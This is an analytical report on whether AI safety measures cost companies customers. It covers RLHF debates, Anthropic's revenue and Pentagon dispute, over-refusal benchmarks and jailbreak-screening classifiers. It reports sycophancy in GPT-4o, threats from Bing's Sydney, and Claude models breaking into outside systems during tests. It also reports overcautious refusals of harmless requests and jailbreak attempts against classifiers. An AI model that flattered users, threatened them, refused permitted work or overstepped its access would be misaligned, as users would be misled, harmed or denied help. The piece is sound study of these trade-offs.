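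But training a model to imitate good conversations is also a way to make it behave well. The two men disagreed about which training method deserved the credit, but neither doubted that people wanted a model that acted like a helpful assistant.

By contrast, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, insulted and threatened some of its users in early 2023, and Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one commenter called Sydney "economically unviable" and blamed the lack of RLHF, relying on another person's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Another commenter pointed out that small differences on ordinary tests may be a poor guide to how much a model will earn once people try to abuse it.

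Large companies therefore have a commercial reason to make a model behave well under provocation as well as on average. But they are paying to avoid embarrassment, and that motive doesn't extend to failures that nobody notices.

### A company that sells itself on safety

Anthropic is the obvious test of whether caution loses a company customers. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, Anthropic tells investors that its unusual legal structure reflects its commitment to AI safety. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance profit against a stated public purpose.

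Anthropic has still grown quickly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported revenue of $17 billion for the three months to the end of September 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter, almost three times its revenue a year before. Anthropic had thus gone from less than half of OpenAI's revenue to about 1.7 times as much. In a December 2025 interview that Fortune (2026) later recalled, Amodei said the most likely outcome was perhaps that Anthropic would pass OpenAI within a year.

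The comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's lead, because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full and OpenAI normally doesn't. Axios reported in October that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI's annualized revenue was calculated with Anthropic's method, and that OpenAI's usual method gave about $50 billion. If the same ratio held for the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue would be $14 billion by Anthropic's method instead of $10 billion, and Anthropic would still be ahead.

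Businesses bring in about 85% of Anthropic's revenue, according to the investment firm InterCapital, and they have good reasons to care about reliability. A bank that builds a model into its software is responsible for the answers the model gives customers, and a programmer who lets a model edit thousands of files needs it to leave the others unchanged. Buyers notice such errors and lose money from them, so a supplier that prevents them can charge more.

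Anthropic's success is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the assumption, that the more careful company inevitably loses its customers. It does not establish whether Anthropic's caution won those customers.

### What else explains the sales

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's advances in coding and cybersecurity had attracted new ones. An article carried by LightSource described Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, as one of the company's fastest-growing products and said it was already generating billions of dollars in annualized revenue.

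Anthropic's third quarter shows how closely sales follow model quality. Revenue grew by 47%, down from about 144% in the second quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributed the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with their rivals. Customers had disliked several versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentioned Anthropic's data retention terms for customers using its Fable model and a reported seasonal drop in demand over the summer.

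In the same quarter, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. That failure is far more worrying than a disappointing version of Opus, but Mowshowitz didn't list it among the causes. One analyst's list proves little, but it is consistent with a market in which buyers care more about how well a model does their work than about how it behaved in a test.

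Price matters too. Anthropic told investors that price cuts and discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Nolan suggests that rivals' price cuts may have prompted these reductions. A supplier whose safety record kept customers from leaving would have less need to match its rivals' prices.

Some of these explanations overlap with everyday good behavior. Customers might see a coding assistant that ignores instructions as a bad product, even if a researcher would call the problem a failure of alignment. People who buy Claude Code are therefore partly paying for alignment, in the everyday sense of a model doing what the user asked. Their purchases are not evidence of demand for safeguards against biological weapons, which most programmers will never encounter.

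A fair test would change a company's reputation for safety without changing its products or prices. The US government's actions in February 2026 came close to such a test.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's contract with the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that the department's AI contracts permit any lawful use. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), a summary of a later court ruling, Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and demanded that Anthropic accept the new term by February 27, and Anthropic refused on February 26.

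The government went much further than ending the contract. It declared the company a supply-chain risk, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Fortune (2026) put the value of the cancelled contract at $200 million. Anthropic's growth figures imply revenue of just under $5 billion in the first quarter, so the contract was worth about four days' sales then and little more than one day's sales by the third quarter.

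Anthropic feared much larger losses. TechRound describes court papers in which Krishna Rao, the company's chief financial officer, wrote that hundreds of millions of dollars in expected Pentagon-related revenue were at risk that year. If the government discouraged companies from working with Anthropic more generally, Rao thought the loss could reach $5 billion. Another executive, Paul Smith, wrote that customers had paused negotiations, cancelled meetings or demanded escape clauses.

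The ban was narrower in practice than it first sounded. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the department's letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department, and that the vast majority of customers were unaffected. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's lawyers had concluded the company could keep working with Anthropic outside defense. Lockheed Martin expected minimal impact because it didn't depend on any one supplier of language models.

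Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded app in the United States on the Saturday after the contract ended, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). It still led Apple's ranking the following Tuesday, according to The Online Citizen's *Claude stays No. 1 on US App Store* (2026), although ChatGPT kept its lead on Android phones.

This is some of the best evidence that a principled refusal can attract customers, because Claude hadn't changed that week. But the new users gave up very little to show their support, since the app was free to download and they didn't have to accept a weaker or slower model. Consumers also provide only a small part of Anthropic's revenue.

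The dispute did no visible damage to Anthropic's sales to businesses. Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, the first full quarter afterward. Axios noted that businesses had already been adopting Claude quickly because of several new products, so the dispute probably didn't cause the increase. The totals also don't show how much more Anthropic might have sold without the dispute.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic lost the contract because of its limits. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal, and Axios reported that the department had agreed to limits similar to Anthropic's. President Trump had just attacked Anthropic as a "Radical Left AI company", which suggests that the government objected to the company as well as its terms. OpenAI then faced a backlash from users and revised its agreement.

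*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The company's S-1 warns investors that, whatever the outcome, customers may still delay or decide against purchases.

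The formal models of an AI race leave out customers as powerful as a government. A government that dislikes a company's precautions can take its business elsewhere, as any buyer can, but it can also try to make other buyers leave. A precaution that costs a company almost nothing in the market could therefore become very expensive if a government objects to it.

### Flattery and cheap models

Customers don't always reward better behavior. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, strikingly sycophantic. The model told people what they wanted to hear, praised bad ideas, and encouraged people's anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

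In an explanation published that May, OpenAI said it had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this had weakened another signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. A small number of users tried the update before release and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company released the update because of the users' response.

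This is how RLHF was designed to work. Anthropic's paid raters had already preferred answers with web addresses that didn't work, and ordinary users have even less reason to check whether praise is deserved. A company that closely follows its customers' immediate preferences can end up with a more popular but less honest model.

Public complaints did force OpenAI to act, so the market corrected the model's flattery once it became ridiculous. Milder flattery might have gone unnoticed and kept users happy. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many people objected that it brought the older model back for paying customers almost immediately. Some of them may have missed its warmth more than its flattery, but a company selling warmth is likely to be tempted to add flattery.

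Business customers often choose cheap models. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models with downloadable weights (their parameters). According to The Record, the chairs found that start-ups and large companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting these models because they cost little, worked well and were easy to customize. The chairs regard the trend as a security risk and want to restrict it, which gives them a reason to present it as widespread.

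OpenRouter lets software developers switch easily between many companies' models. In February 2026, the month Claude reached the top of the app charts, the most used model on OpenRouter came from the Chinese company MiniMax, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked fifth. Developers who can switch this easily are the sort of customer Leike had in mind when he warned that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive.

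The popular Chinese models also follow instructions and hold civil conversations, or they would be of little use to Airbnb, so their popularity doesn't mean that buyers want badly behaved models. But once all the leading products have that training, it gives none of them an advantage, and customers choose on price and ability. A buyer who downloads a model can also remove its refusals, and Halloran found that this need not do much damage to general ability. If such buyers valued the safeguards for their own sake, the ease of removing them would put them off.

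### The case for a negative tax

Many people who work on AI risk changed their minds about the safety tax after seeing RLHF succeed. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, went furthest in *The case for a negative alignment tax*, which argues that alignment can make AI more competitive. It starts from the claim that all the leading companies use RLHF, probably to stay competitive rather than because they fear a catastrophe.

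AE Studio concluded that researchers should look for more techniques like this. A company can skip a safety measure that makes its product worse, but it would lose customers if it skipped one that made the product much better. The best imaginable technique would remove the risk of human extinction and be so useful that everyone trying to build AGI would have to adopt it.

AE Studio's other examples are less convincing. It cited OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, as evidence that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves both ability and safety. Its evidence was that o1 did four times as well as an earlier model on a hard test of resistance to misuse. AE Studio also hoped that building something like empathy into AI systems would make them more capable and more trustworthy. It admitted that much of this was speculative and that robust techniques of this kind didn't yet exist.

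The company surveyed more than 100 alignment researchers working on grants. About 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research were mutually exclusive goals, and about 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance capabilities. Respondents had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to capabilities than the survey found. The assumption had apparently lost much of its support by then, though some researchers thought they were unusual in doubting it.

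Readers of the post objected to the baseline. One expected a model to become more useful, if anything, when raters rewarded helpfulness and ignored harm, because customers often complain about refusals. Anthropic's early tests of helpful-only models support his view.

Another reader separated two meanings of "alignment tax". One is the average effect of alignment work on how useful AI is. The other is how much harder it is to build the first safe AI powerful enough to transform society than the first dangerous one. Alignment work can make AI more useful on average even if the safe version remains much harder to build. Suppose nine alignment techniques each make a chatbot more useful, and a tenth, needed to keep control of a very advanced AI, delays that AI by two years. A careless company can adopt the nine, leave out the tenth and finish two years earlier.

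AE Studio accepted the distinction and replied that it was only arguing for techniques that also reduce the danger. That is a sensible research goal, but it makes the claim about safety's effect on competitiveness depend on what researchers discover. In a later essay, *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, the company told policymakers and investors that alignment research was probably essential to keeping a competitive edge, which is a more general claim than sales of helpful chatbots can support.

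### Amodei's race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market-like forces push its rivals to match it. His argument can hold even if safety puts a company at some competitive disadvantage. He distinguishes this race from hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

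The mechanism is mainly recruitment. Amodei writes that many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice X. When they accept a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He says that once a few candidates have done this, other companies almost always become much more interested in X. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

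Safety work that customers never notice could still help a company recruit. An AI researcher choosing between two employers may know a lot about loss of control and care which of them takes it seriously. Good researchers are scarce, so a company that attracts them through its precautions may gain more capability than it loses to the precautions. The precautions would then give it a net competitive advantage even if every customer was indifferent to them.

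OpenAI's revision of its Pentagon agreement looks like a small example of pressure from customers. The rest of the evidence is mostly Amodei's own experience. He gives no count of how often rivals adopted a practice after losing a recruit, or how fully they adopted it. A rival could publish a policy that sounds like the practice, win back the candidates who cared about it, and change little else. The mechanism should work best for practices that outsiders can check.

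Amodei also acknowledges that the race to the top works better when the careful company is in the lead, because it then has more influence on the others, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He believes Anthropic has managed this tradeoff well, though imperfectly, and points to decisions in which it gave up revenue or part of its lead.

Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed conduct that he thought showed the opposite, including $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and Amodei's reply. Amodei called the deals and research spending ordinary business and conceded that the company could have handled the comment better.

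The comment matters because it can justify almost anything. If a company has to lead to improve the industry, any precaution that slows it enough to lose the lead defeats its own purpose. The company can still adopt every precaution that sets it back only a little, and some that set it back moderately, but the race to the top gives it little incentive to adopt one that would let a careless rival overtake it.

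### Did RLHF research speed up the race?

The commercial success of RLHF suggests that making models behave well in everyday use puts companies at little competitive disadvantage. That success may also be bad for safety, because profitable AI attracts money and competitors. Some people concerned about AI risk therefore concluded that safety researchers had done harm by developing RLHF.

Christiano answered them in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Before 2017, he wrote, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical. He wanted to show that it could work so that people would move on to its deeper problems, such as how to judge an answer that a person can't evaluate. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use many of the same components as RLHF. And while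 nobody had built RLHF, it was hard to interest anyone in how it might eventually fail.

His first reply to the charge of speeding up AI was that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". Imitation worked nearly as well, he argued, and other tricks could fix the obvious problems. Others would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. His wild guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

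Christiano also thought it unwise to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compared this with opposing improvements to the tax code in the hope that more painful taxes would turn the public against taxation. Without RLHF, he argued, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then rushed to catch up once they noticed, making the later stages of development faster and more abrupt. He expected most useful safety work to happen in those later stages, when researchers could study systems close to being dangerous.

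Habryka was not persuaded. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He doubted that RLHF had been inevitable, since Anthropic was the only other company that had set it up, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He also recalled that defenders of RLHF research had told him the work might not happen without them, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that someone else would have done it.

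Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable. The gap narrowed when Habryka explained that he was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. On that basis, $10 billion is an increase of 2 to 5%, and Christiano said he could probably agree. They then tried to convert the money into time:

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| How much sooner AGI arrives because of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
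| Main reason | A small rise in total investment | The new money is aimed more directly at AGI, and might greatly intensify the race |

Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which by his figures would be at least four to eight weeks. Both men were guessing, and even the higher estimate is short compared with the two-year delay Yudkowsky feared for a careful project. Habryka worried more about the number of competitors than about the weeks. He thought Google and Microsoft were less careful than the companies then in the lead, and that their involvement would make AI much harder to regulate.

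His worry fits the early race models, in which adding teams usually raised the risk of disaster. It also complicates the optimistic reading of the market, because the sales that show good behavior is profitable also attract new teams. Christiano conceded part of this point. He thought the best argument that safety researchers had done harm was about their help in training language models in the first place, and had little to do with RLHF.

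He was also more cautious about RLHF than many who cite its success. He rejected the idea that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment, and said that further research was worth doing only if it addressed important failures. He accepted that if training on human judgments proved unworkable for advanced AI, most of the research's benefits would be illusory, which would be a powerful argument against having done it. But he didn't think anyone had shown that it was unworkable. He thought it was still a completely open empirical question whether a model trained this way would learn to deceive its overseers despite simple countermeasures, and that question can't be settled with sales figures.

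## The backlash against overcautious products

Customers want a model that behaves well, but they complain when it refuses harmless requests or distorts its answers to avoid giving offense. Several companies have loosened or withdrawn safeguards after such complaints. These cases are fairly direct evidence that a safety measure can make a product worse, but it is much harder to find out how many sales a company lost as a result.

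### Two image generators

OpenAI's DALL·E 2, released in 2022, made pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI barred violent, sexual and political images, and its safeguards also hindered some legitimate work. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer restrictions and more users, but Leike warned in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that this was only a correlation. Anyone could download Stable Diffusion and run it for free, for instance, while OpenAI kept people waiting months for access to DALL·E 2. Leike gave no usage figures, so his example doesn't show how many users the safeguards drove away. OpenAI loosened one rule in September 2022 by letting people edit pictures of real faces.

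In February 2024, Google switched off the Gemini app's feature for generating images of people, about three weeks after launching it. Users had found that it sometimes showed white historical figures as Black, Asian or Native American. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that critics, including Elon Musk, called Google "woke".

Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but hadn't made exceptions for requests where a range made no sense. Gemini had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that the results were "completely unacceptable" and promised better testing before launches, according to Michigan Public (2024).

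Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* reported that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 5.4% in the days after the pause, which took $96.9 billion off its value. The Nasdaq index fell 0.6% over the same period. A 0.6% fall would have cost Alphabet about $11 billion, so roughly $86 billion of the loss was specific to the company.

But a share price reflects what investors expect, and they weren't necessarily worried about too much caution. An analyst quoted in Bloomberg News' *Alphabet drops during renewed fears about Google’s AI offerings* feared that people would see Google as an unreliable source for AI just as AI was changing how they search. Google more clearly lost time. It had hoped to restore the feature within a couple of weeks, but its *New in Gemini* announced the return only in late August, starting with paying customers.

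### Two chatbots that misread harmless questions

Programmers "kill" a program when they stop it from running. In 2023, a complaint that Anthropic's Claude 2.1 had refused to kill a Python process reached Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Llama 2, which Meta released that July, made similar mistakes. When asked where to buy a can of coke, it warned that the question contained a harmful and illegal request.

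*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for overcaution. It has 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe questions, which the researchers made by changing the safe ones as little as possible. For example, a question about killing a Python process becomes one about killing a person. The test has to count both refusals of safe questions and answers to unsafe ones, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything or by answering everything.

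The researchers read every reply and sorted it into full answers, partial refusals and full refusals:

| Model | Safe questions fully refused | Safe questions partly refused | Unsafe questions fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original instructions | 38% | 21.6% | 0% |
| Llama 2 without them | 14% | 15.6% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B with safety instructions | 9.6% | 9.2% | 3.5% |
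| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 0.5% |

The instructions are a system prompt, text that the developer places before the user's message. Adding one to Mistral's model made it much safer but also much more likely to refuse harmless questions. Meta dropped Llama 2's original system prompt after criticism from Röttger and colleagues and others. Full refusals of safe questions then fell by almost two-thirds, and the model still didn't fully answer any unsafe question. Much of its caution had therefore added no protection that this test could detect, although the test contains only short, simple questions and no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

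Röttger and colleagues think the models were reacting to words such as "kill" regardless of the rest of the sentence. With its original instructions, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that put alarming words in a safe setting, such as a video game. Meta gave the model away, so the refusals didn't cost it any direct sales.

Anthropic did have paying customers. In its launch announcement for Claude 3 in March 2024, carried by AIwire (2024), it admitted under the heading "Fewer Refusals" that earlier models had often refused unnecessarily. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card*, the company had used feedback from customers and users to collect harmless requests that Claude 2.1 tended to refuse, such as one for help with the outline of a science fiction novel, and used them to improve the new models. Wrong refusals on XSTest fell from 35.1% for Claude 2.1 to 9% for Claude 3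 Opus, the largest of the new models. Anthropic evidently believed that refusals put customers off, since it advertised fewer of them, but it didn't say in the announcement how many customers had left.

### Trading one error for the other

XSTest soon became too easy for the leading models. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a much larger test. A language model wrote harmful requests and then rewrote them as harmless ones. Three other models voted on whether each result was safe, which left 80,000 requests. About 1,000 of these, all refused by several leading models, make up a hard set. The test also includes 600 harmful requests to catch models that answer anything.

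Among the 32 models they tested, those that refused more of the harmful requests usually refused more of the safe ones too. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Refusals of safe requests in the hard set also changed greatly from one generation of models to the next:

| Company | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 2.1: 99.8% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 43.8% |
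| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro: 9.7% | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 88.0% |
| Meta | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters: 96.0% | Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters: 3.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5, 2023 version: 57.4% | GPT-3.5, 2024 version: 12.7% |

OpenAI gave up safety for some of this improvement, since the later version of GPT-3.5 refused only 62% of the harmful requests. Google's newer models became safer but also refused far more harmless requests.

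Despite the correlation, the trade-off differs between models. When Cui and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to be safe as well as helpful, it refused about 35% more harmful requests and 55% more safe ones. The same instruction made Mistral's large model refuse about 20% more harmful requests and only 10% more safe ones.

Refusals are also far more common in the hard set than in ordinary use. Claude 3 Opus refused 91% of it, despite doing well on XSTest. Some of those refusals may have been correct. When the researchers checked the three-model vote against human labels, they found that it had passed 16% of harmful requests as safe. They calculate that if a tenth of the requests were harmful before the vote, 1.8% of those that passed would be harmful. That is about 1,400 requests in a collection of 80,000, more than the entire hard set. Because models are right to refuse these requests, they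 would tend to collect in the hard set unless later checks removed them.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

A model's response can fall between full compliance and outright refusal. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method it calls safe completions, which evaluates the model's answer instead of the user's request.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the older approach with two questions about igniting a firework material from a distance. Both called for the same technical details, but one read like an engineering exercise. OpenAI's o3 model answered that one in full and refused the other. The model had learned to judge what the user seemed to intend, so a user could get the details by rewording the question.

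The new method gives each answer a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

reward = h × s

Suppose detailed instructions for something dangerous score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so their reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details and suggests a safe alternative might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model towards the general explanation. Minor breaches of the rules lower the safety score only partly, so they lose less of the reward than serious ones.

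OpenAI compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT users, the new version, trained with safe completions, gave fewer unsafe answers than the old one to dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. Human reviewers compared the two versions' answers to 2,000 requests. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of cases and the old one in 30%, and judged 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the old version's.

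By the automatic grader's scores, though, helpfulness rose only slightly on harmless and dual-use requests, the kinds honest customers send. It rose by more than one point on a four-point scale on openly malicious requests. A bare refusal scores one point and a refusal with some safety advice scores two, so much of that increase may come from more informative refusals.

Yuan and colleagues also tried 620 requests related to biological risks. The new version was as safe as the old one and about half a point more helpful. Of the unsafe answers, 14.7% of GPT-5's could have caused moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's, although the two models differ in many other ways.

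*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. But a vaccine researcher who needs the details these responses leave out still has to get them somewhere else.

### Rare harm and frequent false alarms

Even an accurate safeguard will mostly block honest people if harmful requests are rare. Suppose a company receives a million requests, of which 100 are dangerous, and its filter blocks 95% of the dangerous requests and 1% of the harmless ones. It blocks 95 dangerous requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the blocked requests are harmless.

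In general, if p is the share of requests that are dangerous, t the share of those that the filter catches and f the share of harmless requests that it blocks, then

share of blocked requests that are dangerous = pt / [pt + (1 − p)f]

For half the blocked requests to be dangerous, the filter could wrongly block only about one harmless request in 10,500, an error rate about a hundred times lower than 1%.

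The average also hides which users are wrongly blocked. If 20,000 of the million requests are about biology and nearly all the false alarms are among them, the filter blocks about half of all biology questions, while everyone else hardly notices it.

### Biology and cybersecurity on Claude Fable

Something similar happened when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests, and when one detects a forbidden subject, a less capable Claude model answers instead. Anthropic said more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch, according to *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026).

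People who asked about biology had a very different experience. The Verge, a technology news site, found that Fable wouldn't describe a cell membrane or explain mitochondria, hay fever or asthma drugs. 凤凰网's *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026), a Chinese report on the test, adds that the older model almost always gave a complete answer, so users with such basic questions lost little except the use of the model they had chosen.

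Security professionals complained too. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM, said Fable rejected anything even tangentially related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*). Anthropic acknowledged in a statement that it had made the safeguards too stringent (The Register, *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*).

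Anthropic had also placed hidden limits on requests for help with developing advanced language models. It hid them because attackers can probe a safeguard they can see, and because a hidden one could be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. But users couldn't tell when the limits were affecting them. Within days, in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the limits visible.

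The broad block on biology was deliberate. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic's tests had found that Fable could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic expected the block to frustrate honest users, but it accepted a worse product for people interested in biology because making the block more precise before launch would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

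In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier and, in its own tests, cut biology-related switches by about 85%. Fable could now help with everyday health questions, biology lessons and some clinical work. Anthropic still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists and drug developers couldn't use Fable for their research. In the example of a million requests, an 85% cut would still leave about 1,500 of the 9,999 false alarms, and these would make up 94% of everything the filter blocks.

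Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity than it had on earlier models, knowingly blocking more harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

It is hard to tell what any of this cost in sales. The complaints show that the safeguards annoyed some users, but not how many of them stopped paying.

### Caution or bad aim?

Most of these complaints were about misplaced caution. Refusing to stop a Python program or inventing the race of a historical figure protects nobody. Meta removed many of Llama 2's wrong refusals without making it answer unsafe questions on XSTest, and Anthropic cut Fable's biology blocks while keeping those on the most dangerous subjects. Companies have a strong commercial reason to fix such mistakes, so the mistakes are unlikely to put careful companies at a lasting disadvantage.

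However, public complaints are a biased sample. People enjoy sharing a ridiculous refusal, but someone who wanted a violent or sexual image is more likely to switch quietly to another product. DALL·E 2 may have lost users that way, and a more precise filter wouldn't have kept them. Isolating the effect of caution would require comparing products of similar quality and price whose filters were equally accurate but differed in what they blocked, and none of these cases comes close to that.

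Only the Fable case directly concerns catastrophic risk. The disputes over DALL·E 2 and Gemini were about offensive or misleading pictures, and those over Llama 2 and Claude 2.1 were mostly about ordinary questions. Anthropic tested Claude 3 Opus, a stronger model than Claude 2.1, for dangerous abilities in biology, hacking and acting on its own. It found no sign of catastrophic risk, even in a version that refused less, so Claude 2.1's extra refusals were probably not preventing a catastrophe.

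Fable's remaining biology blocks are the best example of caution that has a commercial cost even when it is well aimed. Most people who ask detailed virology questions are presumably honest, and some would pay a lot for a good answer. Anthropic turns them away, and a rival without the block could sell to them. Anthropic can't tell from the question alone whether someone is honest, so it plans to give vetted researchers separate access.

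## What safeguards against catastrophic misuse cost their developers

Safeguards meant to stop people from using AI for weapons or major cyberattacks cost developers sales when they also turn away honest customers. Developers also pay for computers to check each request, researchers to build and test the safeguards, and security to keep thieves from copying the model. Sometimes they delay a model's release for months. Researchers have measured the computing costs fairly well, but most public information about lost sales comes from the companies themselves.

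### Screening prompts and answers

Training a model to refuse is a weak defense against a determined attacker. In one of Anthropic's tests, a Claude model with only its ordinary safety training blocked 14% of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Adding the two classifiers described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) raised that share to more than 95%.

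The developers start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow and forbid. It allows explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A model trained only to be helpful writes sample requests and answers for each category. Software then translates, rewords and disguises these samples so the classifiers learn to recognize the same content in other forms.

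One classifier checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it, estimating at every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Harmless answers can still appear word by word.

A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more honest users. Sharma and colleagues made their first version very strict and offered up to $15,000 for a successful jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic couldn't have sold it.

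An improved version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted subjects. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

That version covered only chemical weapons. With a different constitution that also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, the same methods wrongly blocked about 1.74% of traffic. The share of traffic wrongly blocked therefore depends heavily on how many dangers a company tries to cover.

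### A cheaper second generation

Attackers later found ways to disguise requests and answers so that neither looked dangerous by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier built to catch these attacks by reading the answer together with the prompt. It was harder to fool but took 50% more computation than the previous system.

They then cut the cost by giving most conversations only a quick check. As a language model writes, it produces a great many intermediate numbers, and a simple formula called a probe can look for signs of harmful content in them at almost no cost. Only suspicious conversations go on to a full classifier. If the quick check costs a, the full check costs b, and a share q of conversations needs both, the average cost is

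cost per conversation = a + q × b

In the final system, a was close to zero and q was about 5.5%, so Anthropic ran only about one in 18 of the full checks.

| System | Computing cost (previous system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attack attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system, with separate checks of prompt and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
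| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The new system adds less than 1% to the cost of running a model, assuming the previous one added about 23.7%, as in 2025. Refusals improved less. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the previous system's rate in their own comparison was only 0.073%.

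How well these safeguards work is harder to measure than the burden they place on developers. The rate in the table's last row is based on one serious weakness found in about 198,000 attempts, so the true rate could be quite different. Experts working outside the bounty program also found a general way around the system in the third row, though it took substantial effort and automated tools.

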